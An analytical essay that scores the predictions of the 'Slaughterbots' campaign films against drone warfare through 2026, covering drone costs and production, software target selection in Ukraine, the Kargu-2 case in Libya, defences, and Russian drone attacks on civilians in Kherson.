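# The "Slaughterbots" films of 2017 and 2021 as forecasts, compared with real drone warfare

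## What did the two films show, and what did their makers predict?

*Slaughterbots* is a campaign film, just under eight minutes long, about tiny flying robots that hunt down and kill people without a pilot. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, released it in November 2017 with Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. The Institute released a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, on 30 November 2021. Both films are meant to win support for an international treaty against such weapons. They also depict a future in enough detail to compare with the drone warfare that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A fair comparison must first separate what the filmmakers believed from what they included for dramatic effect.

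### The story in each film

The 2017 film opens as a product launch. The chief executive of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, shows an applauding audience a drone that fits in the palm of a hand. It has face recognition and, according to Longreads, carries three grams of explosive. It dives at a mannequin with a sound like a gunshot and leaves a small hole in the forehead. The executive then plays footage of the drones killing people and says, in a line quoted by Vice, "Now trust me, these are all bad guys." Heavier drones blow holes in walls to let the small ones into buildings. The executive says that nuclear weapons are obsolete and that a $25 million order of drones is enough to kill half a city. Margaritoff (2017), in *Slaughterbots Short Film Warns of the Dangers of Weaponized Drones*, quotes the end of his pitch: "Just characterize him, release the swarm, and rest easy."

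Other people then get the weapons. Drones attack members of the US Congress and then university students in several countries, whom Common Dreams (2017) described as human rights advocates. The attackers choose the students by their online activity, and nobody learns who sent the drones. At the end, Russell appears as himself and calls the film "more than just speculation", because it shows the result of combining and shrinking technologies that already exist. He says this future can still be prevented, but "the window to act is closing fast", a line also quoted in *'Slaughterbots' Video Depicts a Dystopian Future of Autonomous Killer Drones* (McDonald, 2017).

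The 2021 film assumes the weapons already exist and shows how people use them. Its title imitates a line of computer code that instructs a weapon to kill if its sensor detects a human. Attackers send the machines against protesters and police, robbers use them in bank raids, and assassins use them on scientists. In the Future of Life Institute's press release for the film, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), autonomous weapons have become "the tool of choice" for any group that wants to commit large-scale violence. Unlike the 2017 film, the sequel also offers a solution, which follows a proposal by the International Committee of the Red Cross for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

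### How the films came about

Russell became involved in 2013, when Human Rights Watch asked him to back a campaign against "killer robots". The campaigners worried mostly about mistakes, such as a robot shooting a child who is holding a toy gun. In the 2022 essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell calls that emphasis a strategic error. He thought machines would get better at telling soldiers from civilians, and he was more afraid that weapons needing no operator could be sent out by the million. He made this case to diplomats in Geneva in 2015. That summer 4,667 AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban, but newspapers kept illustrating the subject with pictures of the Terminator.

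In an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Russell told Crowder (2017) about a meeting with a very senior US defence official. The official said seriously that his experts saw no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the rogue computer in the Terminator films. Russell reasoned that if this man did not understand what the researchers meant, probably nobody else did either, and that a video might make it clear.

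Russell wrote a one-page treatment. Space Digital, a film and effects company, turned it into a script that, by Russell's account, kept little of the original. The idea of the chief executive's presentation "came entirely from the production company", so Russell did not invent the character who makes the film's most quotable predictions. The Institute paid for the production, and every drone on screen is computer-generated, including the one in the executive's hand.

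Russell showed the film in Geneva on 13 November 2017, the first day of the first formal expert talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States have discussed the subject under this UN treaty since 2014, and they decide by consensus. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018) credits the video with a central part in press coverage throughout the fortnight. The film had more than two million views by late December, according to *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) by Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Scharre praised the film as propaganda but rejected its argument. By the time of the sequel, the Institute counted more than 70 million views.

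Other early reactions were divided in the same way. Lee, in *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins?*, thought the film would probably cause panic. He predicted that selective killing on a mass scale would cost too much for terrorists and most armies, since murderers can already kill effectively with machetes and ordinary vehicles. Steve Wright, who argued the other side in the same article, saw the film more as a wake-up call than as a realistic portrayal. The security researcher Weaver accepted the threat as presented and wanted governments to fund anti-drone research immediately. Russell reports that many of his AI colleagues thought the executive's presentation was real.

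### Five terms

An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Russell compares it to a chess program, which people write and start, but which then chooses its own moves in positions they never saw. The weapon likewise acts on what its camera picks up, which the person who launched it could not have known. The definition does not require malice or self-awareness. Borderline cases are open to argument, and in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), Russell used a narrower version that covers only weapons aimed at people. The films call a small, cheap autonomous drone built to kill people a *slaughterbot*.

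An *FPV drone* (for "first-person view") is a small aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera. Pilots often fly these drones, loaded with explosives, straight into their targets. An FPV drone can look much like a slaughterbot, but a human picks the victim and steers, so confusing the two would make the films seem more accurate than they were.

A *swarm* is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so a hundred drones each flown by its own pilot are not a swarm. Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, stressed on the podcast that the drones in a swarm share information, so one drone's mistake can spread to ten thousand.

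Russell uses the term *scalable weapon* for a weapon whose killing power grows with the number launched, without needing more people to operate it. He compares this to Google, which answers billions of queries by adding computers rather than staff. "It's the same with death," he told Crowder. He therefore classes autonomous drones with nuclear and biological weapons, even though each drone kills only one person.

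### Nine claims

The executive's statements on stage are a sales pitch. The events in the film, such as students dying in a lecture hall, are a scenario that its makers thought plausible enough to put on screen. The statements that Russell or the Institute made in their own names, in Russell's closing appeal or in interviews and press releases, are predictions they can fairly be held to. Crowder asked Russell whether the executive was right that nothing can stop the drones, or whether that was salesmanship. "Well, of course, he would say that," Russell replied, but he then agreed with a good part of it. In the nine claims below, the pitch, the scenario and the makers' own statements are kept apart as far as the record allows.

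1. Manufacturers will mass-produce cheap drones that kill individual people. The executive's $25 million for half a city would come to $50 a victim in a city of a million. Speaking for himself in February 2023, in Zeta Alpha's *Why cheap autonomous weapons shouldn't be conceived*, Russell went lower. Landmines sell for about $6, he said, and autonomous weapons might cost about as much within a few years if states went down this route.

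2. The drones will be palm-sized and will kill with a few grams of explosive. The film shows this in its first scene. Russell's essay has the same weapon, a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish with three grams of explosive, lethal at close range.

3. The drones will choose their human targets themselves. The whole case for a treaty rests on this claim. *Terminal guidance*, meaning software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight, does not satisfy it where a person has already chosen the target.

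4. The drones will work in coordinated swarms. On screen they divide the labour, some breaching walls and others killing. Russell told Crowder that a finished weapon would probably need the ability for many drones to attack one person at once. His argument about scale does not depend on it, though: a hundred thousand autonomous drones that ignored one another would still need no pilots.

5. A few people will be able to kill on a mass scale. The half-destroyed city exists only in the executive's pitch, but here Russell goes further than the character. In the essay he imagines a shipping container that holds a million of the weapons, and a person who types a command, presses return and wipes out a million people. He calls the container scenario speculative.

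6. There will be no effective defence. "They cannot be stopped" is a line from the film. Russell's own version is more careful. He told Crowder that he knew of no effective countermeasure: the US Navy's laser could shoot down one fairly large drone at a time, builders could harden drones against electromagnetic pulses, and defensive swarms would have to stand ready almost everywhere. Yet in Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?* he expected that people "will come up with countermeasures", while doubting that these would hold against swarms in the millions.

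7. The weapons will spread to terrorists, criminals and attackers whom nobody can identify. Both films depict this, and in the press release for the sequel Max Tegmark, the Institute's co-founder, warned of cheap weapons of mass destruction in the hands of "anyone who wants one". Russell had told Crowder something that sits awkwardly with the plot of the 2017 film. A group with only a few dozen drones "may as well have human pilots", he said, since pilots would for the time being do the job better; autonomy pays only when the numbers run to tens of thousands.

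8. Attackers will pick victims by identity or profile. In the 2017 film face recognition finds named people, and online activity marks out the students. Russell's essay extends the idea to whole categories, for example all males between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of an ethnic or religious group.

9. Governments have a short time in which to ban such weapons, and will more likely than not let it pass. The urgency comes from Russell's closing appeal and from the sequel, which the Institute released just before a CCW review conference in December 2021. The pessimism is Russell's alone: he told Crowder that the odds of a ban within a decade were below even.

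### How to score them

The makers have invited a comparison with real events. The Future of Life Institute writes on its *If Human* web page that the 2017 film "warned the world of what was coming" and that the sequel shows that autonomous weapons "have arrived". Each claim gets one of four marks, based on evidence up to November 2026. *Happened* means that reliable accounts show real use in the form the claim describes. *Partly happened* means that one essential element is present and another is missing, for example if a drone had the right size and price but a human chose the victim. *Not yet* means that there is no reliable account of it happening. *Cannot be scored* means that the available evidence could not settle the claim, for instance because a drone's wreckage seldom reveals whether software or a pilot made the last decision.

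A demonstration or a manufacturer's brochure shows that somebody can build a weapon, but it is weaker evidence for a forecast than actual use. A claim also deserves little credit if it was already true when the film came out. Vice reported in 2017 that the Islamic State group was bombing people from commercial drones, so the basic idea of a cheap drone that kills took no foresight.

Neither film gives a date, so a defender can always say that the events it shows are still to come. For the same reason, the films deserve less credit as forecasts if those events do happen. Russell's own remarks are easier to check, especially his guess that a crash effort modeled on the Manhattan Project could produce the weapon in under two years, though that guess only covers what would happen if a government tried.

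The larger condition is whether governments agree to a treaty banning the weapons. The films are warnings, so they describe what happens if nobody heeds them. If governments had agreed on a ban in 2019 and no slaughterbot had ever flown, the first eight claims would have gone untested, and the Institute could reasonably have called the film a success. The absence of these weapons counts against the forecast only if there is no effective ban, and then only gradually, as years pass in which someone could have built them. If the weapons appeared without a ban, that would bear out the warning about them, but it would not show that a ban would have prevented them, because no one can observe what would have happened if governments had signed one.

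## Does the weapon in the films exist?

No reliable account up to November 2026 describes the use of a complete slaughterbot, a palm-sized drone that finds a person by itself and kills with a few grams of explosive. Its features exist separately, but some are much more common than others. Cheap killing drones have become the main weapon of a large war. Software has begun to pick targets, though mostly objects rather than people. Drones that coordinate are still rare and work in small groups.

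### Price, numbers and casualties

Ukraine made between 3,000 and 5,000 FPV drones in 2022 and about 3 million in 2025, according to Just Security. Denys Shmyhal, then the defence minister, gave a matching figure for 2025, reported in Hubina's *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (2025). Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) puts production of all types of drones at 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025. Some larger figures are for production capacity. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year. President Volodymyr Zelensky's figure of 10 million drones, reported in TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026*, also seems to be for capacity.

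Russian figures are less complete. President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that the army had received more than 1.5 million drones the year before. One type is the Molniya, a cheap attack drone that looks like a model aeroplane. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month. At that rate, Russia would be launching at least 360,000 of them a year.

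An FPV drone costs $300 to $400, according to Just Security. *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (vctr.media, 2026) lists larger models with 10-inch propellers at 10,000 to 35,000 hryvnias, or very roughly $220 to $780. The executive's offer came to $50 a victim, less than a quarter of the price of even the cheapest of these drones.

The real cost of a casualty is much higher, because most drones do not hit anyone. *Enter the killer robots* (Kramer, May 2026) cites Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, as saying that about 35,000 Russians were killed or wounded each month. The Security Council attributes 60 percent of Russian losses to FPV drones. If those rates held for a year, 3 million drones would cause about 250,000 casualties, or twelve drones and some $4,000 per casualty. This estimate combines figures from different months, and many of the drones were aimed at vehicles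 or buildings, but no reasonable correction would bring the cost down to $50.

Fedorov later gave a higher figure. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), he said that drones cause about 95 percent of Russian casualties along the front. His figure covers all Ukrainian drones, while the Security Council counted only FPV drones. Both figures come from officials of a country at war, and Fedorov had staked his career on drones. Even the lower figure would make FPV drones, which barely existed as a weapon in 2021, the leading cause of casualties on the battlefield.

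Manufacturers now mass-produce cheap drones that kill individual people, as Claim 1 predicted. The films were wrong about the price and did not show how many people the drones would need. Russia expects to need nearly a million drone specialists by 2030, most of them operators and technicians, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a 2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Although that total includes civilian work, it is hard to reconcile with Russell's scalable weapon, which adds killing power without adding staff.

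### Size

The drones that kill people in war are much bigger than the one the executive holds in the film. A 10-inch FPV drone is about as wide as a large tray and usually carries a kilogram or more of explosive. According to CSIS, the first Molniya carried several kilograms over 30 to 40 kilometres. That payload is about a thousand times the three grams in the film.

The Swiss government found in a 2018 test that a three-gram charge could penetrate a human skull, so the film's weapon would be lethal if it reached its victim, but reaching the victim would be difficult. Kramer describes a zone along the front, wider than the 18-mile range of standard artillery shells, in which either army can use drones to kill anyone it finds. A palm-sized drone has too little battery to cross much of this zone, and its charge would do nothing to a truck or a dugout. The drone would also have to touch its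 victim in exactly the right place, whereas a kilogram of explosive can kill with a near miss.

Palm-sized military drones exist. Kramer saw one at a Ukrainian arms exhibition in March 2026, but it was for surveillance. The verdict on claim 2 is therefore *not yet*. Nothing in physics rules the weapon out, and a secret service might want it more than an army does. In the war so far, range and payload have been more useful than small size, and both lead designers towards larger aircraft.

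### Who chooses the target?

An attack has five steps: searching an area, recognising a possible target, choosing to attack it, approaching it and striking. With an ordinary FPV drone, the pilot does all five through a video link. If jamming breaks the link, the drone is lost. The link is weakest just before impact, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings.

Engineers found two ways around jamming. With fibre-optic control, the drone unrolls a thin glass cable that carries the picture and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. The pilot still does everything, and the cable adds weight and can snag. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target and software completes the flight even if the link fails. *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet*, published in 2025 by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, traced the spread of this software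 to jamming. It added that these drones still relied on people to tell targets apart.

The Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, divides the work between pilot and software. Dozens of Ukrainian units use it, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). At a test near Kyiv, a pilot flew the drone towards an old car moving along a dirt road, selected the car on a screen and let go of the control stick. The drone flew the rest of the way by itself, as it is designed to do over the last 500 metres. The company's head of testing said that humans select the target, as the pilot did in this test of one drone in one mode. But the company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said that this kind of software can also choose a target autonomously.

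Azhnyuk's claim to NPR that AI can make an army "10,000 times more effective" is a sales pitch. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that automatic guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 or 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent. Her estimate did not come from a controlled trial, but a gain even close to that size would explain why armies want the software even when they have plenty of pilots.

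Some reports from autumn 2026 describe less autonomy than their headlines suggest. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"), Martyshchenko's October report for Radio Svoboda, quotes someone delighted that the software spots a target from a kilometre away and puts a square around it, even when "you" cannot see it. The quote describes a person still watching a screen while software searches for and recognises targets. A month earlier, UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) concluded that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

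Better evidence that software made the choice comes from the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone flew towards a gas station there, hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. Kramer (2026) interviewed Ukrainian officers and drone experts for *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. They said that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station, and that its software then selected the exact target, probably propane tanks, once it was close. Bondar told Kramer it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

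Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026) lists the physical evidence for autonomy: the drones had cameras but no antennas for talking to an operator, none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting, and each carried a small commercial Nvidia computer. Ukrainian officials said the computer was unencrypted and held code that showed which kinds of object the drone would attack. Kramer's colleagues photographed the computers in two other drones from the attacks, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. They did not publish pictures of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so readers depend on Ukrainian investigators for the evidence about that drone. The computer costs a few hundred dollars, about as much as a whole FPV drone.

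| Step | Ordinary FPV drone | Lupynis-10-TFL-1 | Molniya in Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Pilot | Pilot | Humans chose the gas station; software searched it |
| Recognise | Pilot | Pilot, with help from software | Software |
| Choose | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Approach | Pilot | Software, over the last 500 metres | Software |
| Strike | Pilot | Software, once the pilot has selected the target | Software |

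The Zaporizhzhia drone counts as an autonomous weapon because software made the final choice, though it would not count under Russell's narrower definition, which covers only weapons aimed at people. It is also quite different from the drone in the film. A human had already limited its search to one gas station, where it was looking for tanks and missed them. Neither a human nor the software selected the three people who died.

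Other cases look similar. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who took captured V2Us apart found no parts that would let an operator control them, and observers saw them select targets independently. Fedorov told Kramer that a Ukrainian drone with no radio link, which chooses its own targets, had made test strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not gone into mass production. In each case the published accounts do not establish whether the software was looking for people. The Fourth Law's tester listed vehicles, tanks and flying objects as what his software recognises, and Fedorov's aides said in the spring that Ukrainian AI was mostly learning to identify equipment, not soldiers.

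One account describes drones hunting soldiers. According to the Ukrainian drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut in mid-2024 with no connection to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he told *New Scientist*. People who flew other drones over the area afterwards found that "a couple of soldiers" and a truck had been hit. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* describes his statements as the only evidence for the attack, and says that Ukrainian defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) also treats the story as unconfirmed. A drone engineer has some reason to exaggerate, but talking about a test that seems to break the ministry's rules could also get him into trouble.

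Claim 3, that drones would choose their human targets themselves, has *partly happened*. There is good physical evidence that software has made the final choice in real attacks, but the only evidence that it has chosen to kill a particular person is still one man's word. A pilot picked the target for nearly all the drones behind the casualty figures.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Future of Life Institute said in 2021 that slaughterbots had already been used in battle. Such statements were based on a case in Libya, where forces of the UN-recognised government pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar in March 2020. A UN panel of experts reported a year later that combat drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives into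 its target. The panel said the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

The passage shows that the panel believed the Kargu-2 could attack autonomously and was present in the fighting, but it doesn't show that anyone switched on the autonomous mode in a particular attack. The panel named no victim of the Kargu-2 and published no data from a recovered drone that could show whether a person or the drone chose the targets. The word "remotely" could equally mean that a pilot controlled the drone. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator has to approve an attack. Kallenborn, who studied the case at the time, said a killer robot had "quite possibly" been used.

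That was a fair reading, and the Institute's statement went beyond it. The Libyan episode cannot be scored, so it does not count toward claim 3. The later evidence from Zaporizhzhia is stronger because investigators had the machines themselves.

### Swarms

Large drone attacks can look like swarms even when people do most of the coordinating, as they did in two attacks in 2025. In September Russia sent more than 800 long-range drones and decoys at Ukraine in a single night, but human planners had set their routes and timing. Ukraine had attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones on 1 June, and Zelensky said a matching number of operators had taken part.

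Automatic coordination has happened on a much smaller scale. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times, typically with one scouting drone and two bombers, and with as many as eight drones in total. Soldiers marked out the target area and decided whether to attack, and the drones coordinated which would strike and when. CSIS describes V2Us that fly in groups and seem to recognise one another by visual markings, behaviour it calls "swarm-like". The six drones at Zaporizhzhia were not transmitting, so they could not have shared information by radio.

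Russian industry has promised much more. In 2021 the Kronshtadt Group presented a large unmanned aircraft that would direct up to ten small drones, and the group would reassign tasks in flight. CSIS found no public evidence that anyone had fielded the system, and Ukrainian soldiers it interviewed had not seen it either. Since Russia readily tries half-finished weapons in combat, CSIS infers that the system never got past the concept stage.

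Claim 4 has *partly happened*. A few drones can now divide up an attack, but no real swarm matches the film's, in which large numbers of drones work inside a building, some breaking through walls and others killing people. Russell's argument about scale never depended on swarms, so the shortage of evidence under claim 3 weakens it more than the absence of such swarms does.

### How long did people think it would take?

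Russell says that when he asked colleagues in robotics about the weapon, they answered "18 months, tops". Even if those months are counted from the film's release in November 2017, rather than from 2013, when he joined the campaign, they ended by the middle of 2019. Nobody had fielded the weapon by then, so the answer was wrong as a prediction of events. But his colleagues may have meant only how long the engineering would take if someone funded it, which would be close to Russell's own estimate of under two years for a crash project.

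No government is known to have run such a project, so his estimate cannot be checked directly. The closest comparison is the war in Ukraine, which suggests that it was too short. Kokhanovskyy's reported test came a little over two years after the full-scale invasion, and the Zaporizhzhia attack came more than four years after it. Both sides had urgent reasons to try and spent heavily on drones, but most of that money went into piloted ones, and neither side was trying to make something that fits in a hand.

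The slower forecasts were too slow. Campaigners had spoken of 20 to 30 years, which from 2013 would mean 2033 at the earliest. Russell recalls that the Russian ambassador in Geneva dismissed the 2017 film by saying that such weapons were 25 or 30 years away. The ambassador may yet be right about the complete palm-sized assassin drone, but the Russian army appears to have needed less than nine years to get a drone that picks its own target.

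## Have such drones been used for mass killing, assassination and terror?

Small drones have been used for terror and in assassination attempts, but as of November 2026 there is no confirmed case of autonomous drones killing people on a mass scale. Human pilots flew the drones in the best-documented campaign against civilians, in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson. Scharre and Russell were arguing about whether anything worse was likely within weeks of the first film's release.

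### The argument in IEEE Spectrum

Scharre published his criticism in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in December 2017. He accepted that the technology existed, but in the opening that CNAS reprinted he called the film "very much science fiction". Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions that he thought the story needed:

- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones and use them as weapons of mass destruction.
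- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre rated these from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". Anyone could turn a hobby drone into a crude autonomous weapon, he wrote, and governments could no more prevent that than they could stop people driving cars into crowds. But he doubted that terrorists could get good autonomous drones in large numbers.

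Russell replied in January 2018 in *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*, written with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. They still thought autonomous weapons could plausibly become scalable weapons of mass destruction, and they called it "wishful thinking" to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), Russell said that people could already build a prototype and that the remaining barrier was mass production. If states allowed factories to make the weapons openly, he said, lethal swarms could become as easy to buy as assault rifles, and one person could use thousands of the weapons at once, which is impossible with rifles.

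In the final reply of *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre wrote that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible but disagreed about how governments and other institutions would react. Armed groups had just attacked a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones and a Saudi-flagged oil tanker with three remote-controlled boats. He predicted more attacks of this kind, with larger numbers and greater autonomy, but not on a scale that would justify the term "weapons of mass destruction".

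His prediction has held up well so far, though not all of his reasoning has. Governments mass-produce drones by the million, but they use them mainly as battlefield weapons, and the drones are much bigger than the film's. Military-grade drones are now so close to hobby equipment that governments cannot keep them out of other hands by locking up their arsenals. Schneier (2023), in *The Future of Drone Warfare*, quotes Pavlo Tsybenko, then acting director of a Ukrainian drone academy, as saying that his staff built a $400 attack drone from Chinese microchips and parts bought on AliExpress.

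Scharre's doubts about large terrorist attacks also look too sweeping after 7 October 2023, when Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Hamas fighters used small drones against observation posts, but gunmen did nearly all the killing, which fits Lee's early objection that mass murderers already have simpler weapons.

### What $25 million would buy

The executive's price for half a city is right only if every drone costs $50 and kills a different person. Figures from the war change the sum a good deal. Suppose a buyer spends the whole $25 million on FPV drones at $400 each, leaving nothing for pilots, spare batteries or transport. Suppose also that each drone that arrives kills exactly one person, but that 75 percent never arrive, which is the loss rate that Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, gives for some current types.

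| | The film's offer, for a city of a million | FPV drones |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one drone | $50 | $400 |
| Drones for $25 million | 500,000 | 62,500 |
| Share that arrive | 100 percent | 25 percent |
| Deaths | 500,000 | 15,625 |
| Pilots for a simultaneous attack | None | 62,500 |

This gives about 3 percent of the film's death toll, which is still too high because most people hit by drones survive. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026) records that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025. If each arriving drone hit one person and the same proportion died, the order would kill about 2,300 people. That would be a catastrophe close in scale to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but it would kill far fewer people than the half a city in the film.

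The attackers would need fewer pilots if they spread the flights out. Choussat writes that an armed FPV drone usually flies for only 15 minutes. A pilot who worked for ten hours without a break could make 40 flights, so about 1,560 pilots could fly the whole order in a day. No pilot could keep up that pace, and most of the city would be indoors long before the attack ended.

Russell told Crowder he thought autonomy was necessary for using tens of thousands of drones, and an order of 62,500 is in that range. But both armies in the war fly far more than that with human pilots, by training many people and flying every day for years, so the number of drones alone doesn't determine whether autonomy is needed. His argument still applies to a small group that wants to launch all its drones at once. No group has done this yet, so the verdict on claim 5, that a few people will be able to kill on a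 mass scale, is *not yet*.

Older weapons are still better at killing many people at once. On 2 November 2026, bombs hit a school in Komyshuvakha, in south-eastern Ukraine, where civilians had gathered for aid. Ukrainian authorities counted 72 dead, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026). Short-range drones had killed 68 civilians across the whole country in all of October.

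### Chicken wire and other defences

In 2017 Russell knew of no effective countermeasure to such drones. Scharre, quoted in Mind Matters, thought that "something as simple as chicken wire" could defeat the ones in the film. Two years later he told Breaking Defense that jamming, microwaves, nets, other drones and bullets all worked against small drones. A friend of his had shot down a small drone, which turned out to be American, in Iraq in 2005.

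Jamming became the most important of these defences in Ukraine, but it does not stop a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable or one that steers itself. Shooting drones down has worked better than some experts expected. Tsybenko said in 2023 that it was "almost impossible" to shoot down an FPV drone, which can fly at 150 kilometres an hour. But according to Oleksandr Prokudin, the governor of Kherson region, Russia launched more than 5,500 FPV drones over the region in the first week of June 2026 and defenders shot down most of them (Radio Svoboda). Even the police in Kherson shoot down drones (Kushnir 2026, *'This Is My Home'*). Interceptors are most useful against large drones that fly a fixed route. A small drone near the treetops is hard to see on radar, and Choussat notes that shooting it down can easily cost more than the drone is worth.

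"Only a net can help," Tsybenko said, and he predicted nets above cities all over Europe. Ukraine now has miles of netting over its roads and parts of some cities. These nets are probably the closest real test of the chicken wire Scharre suggested as a defence, and they would work even better against a palm-sized drone with three grams of explosive than against an FPV drone with a kilogram. In the film, larger drones blow holes in such barriers. Scharre answered that defenders should use several layers.

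It is difficult to say how much each defence contributes, because armies have good reasons to keep their success rates secret and officials have good reasons to exaggerate them. The 75 percent loss rate also includes drones that failed because of bad weather, faulty parts or pilot error, as well as those stopped by defences.

Still, "They cannot be stopped" is false of every drone used in large numbers, so claim 6 is rated *not yet*. Russell's more careful point, that defenders would have to be ready almost everywhere, has held up better, since a net protects only the street beneath it. Stopping three drones out of four would be a good result for most air defences, but more than 1,300 out of 5,500 would still get through. Russell also said that a slaughterbot would need to be only 50 percent reliable, because an attacker with enough cheap drones can accept losses. The war has not tested these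 defences against a large autonomous attack, against which jamming would be useless.

### Kherson

Kherson lies on the Dnipro River, with Russian forces on the opposite bank. Since July 2024 Russian pilots have hunted civilians there with small drones. The most thorough account is *They are hunting us* (2025), by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine. The commission interviewed 91 people and worked out the locations of 124 videos of attacks, in Kherson city and 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of the river.

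The pilots mostly flew ordinary commercial drones that they had altered to drop explosives. These drones could return for another load. The pilots attacked people who were walking, cycling or waiting for a bus, and the ambulances that came to help. A 47-year-old woman was walking her dog when two drones approached. She tried to hide under a bush, and the explosives landed on either side of her. She survived with concussion and shrapnel wounds.

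The commission had strong evidence that the pilots knew whom they were attacking. Telegram channels linked to the Russian units posted hundreds of videos from the drones' cameras, in which the victims were plainly civilians. Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 dead and 1,405 injured in two districts of the region between June 2024 and 10 March 2025. The commission concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity, and that their main purpose was to spread terror.

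By September 2025, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine had found the same pattern of Russian drone attacks on civilians in three provinces, over more than 300 kilometres (*UN Commission says Russian drones target civilians and destroy infrastructure*, 2025). A month later, UN News (2025) reported that the commission had also found that the attacks amounted to the forcible transfer of population, another crime against humanity. Russia accuses Ukraine of similar attacks, but the commission could not settle those accusations because Russia did not give it access or respond to its questions.

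The attacks have continued. In August 2026 CBS News' *Videos shows drone attacking vegetable vendor in Ukraine* (2026) covered footage of an attack that Zelensky called a "human safari". According to Mukhina's *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine's Kherson Oblast* (2026), the governor said at the end of October that 140,000 people remained in the region and that drones struck it up to 6,500 times a week. The weekly figure is similar to his June count of launches, so it may include drones that defenders shot down.

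Few of these drones kill anyone. The monitoring mission's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) reports that all weapons together killed six people and injured 105 in Kherson region in October. The toll was lower than in earlier months, perhaps partly because of a local ceasefire. But even if Russia had launched only a quarter of the governor's maximum that month, and all 68 civilians killed by short-range drones across Ukraine had died in Kherson, Russia would still have used more than 100 drones for each death.

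Terror does not require many deaths, however. In Kherson, shops closed, buses stopped running and thousands of people left. The sequel's makers were right that cheap drones could make ordinary life unbearable, but they expected software to find and attack people. In Kherson, human pilots watched each victim on a screen and decided to attack, so human control did not protect the victims.

### Armed groups and assassins

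Armed groups now use small drones on several continents. The Islamic State group used them before the first film came out. Mexican drug cartels have since dropped explosives from drones on rivals, soldiers and villages. These attacks generally involve a few drones flown by people, as Russell expected of small attacks.

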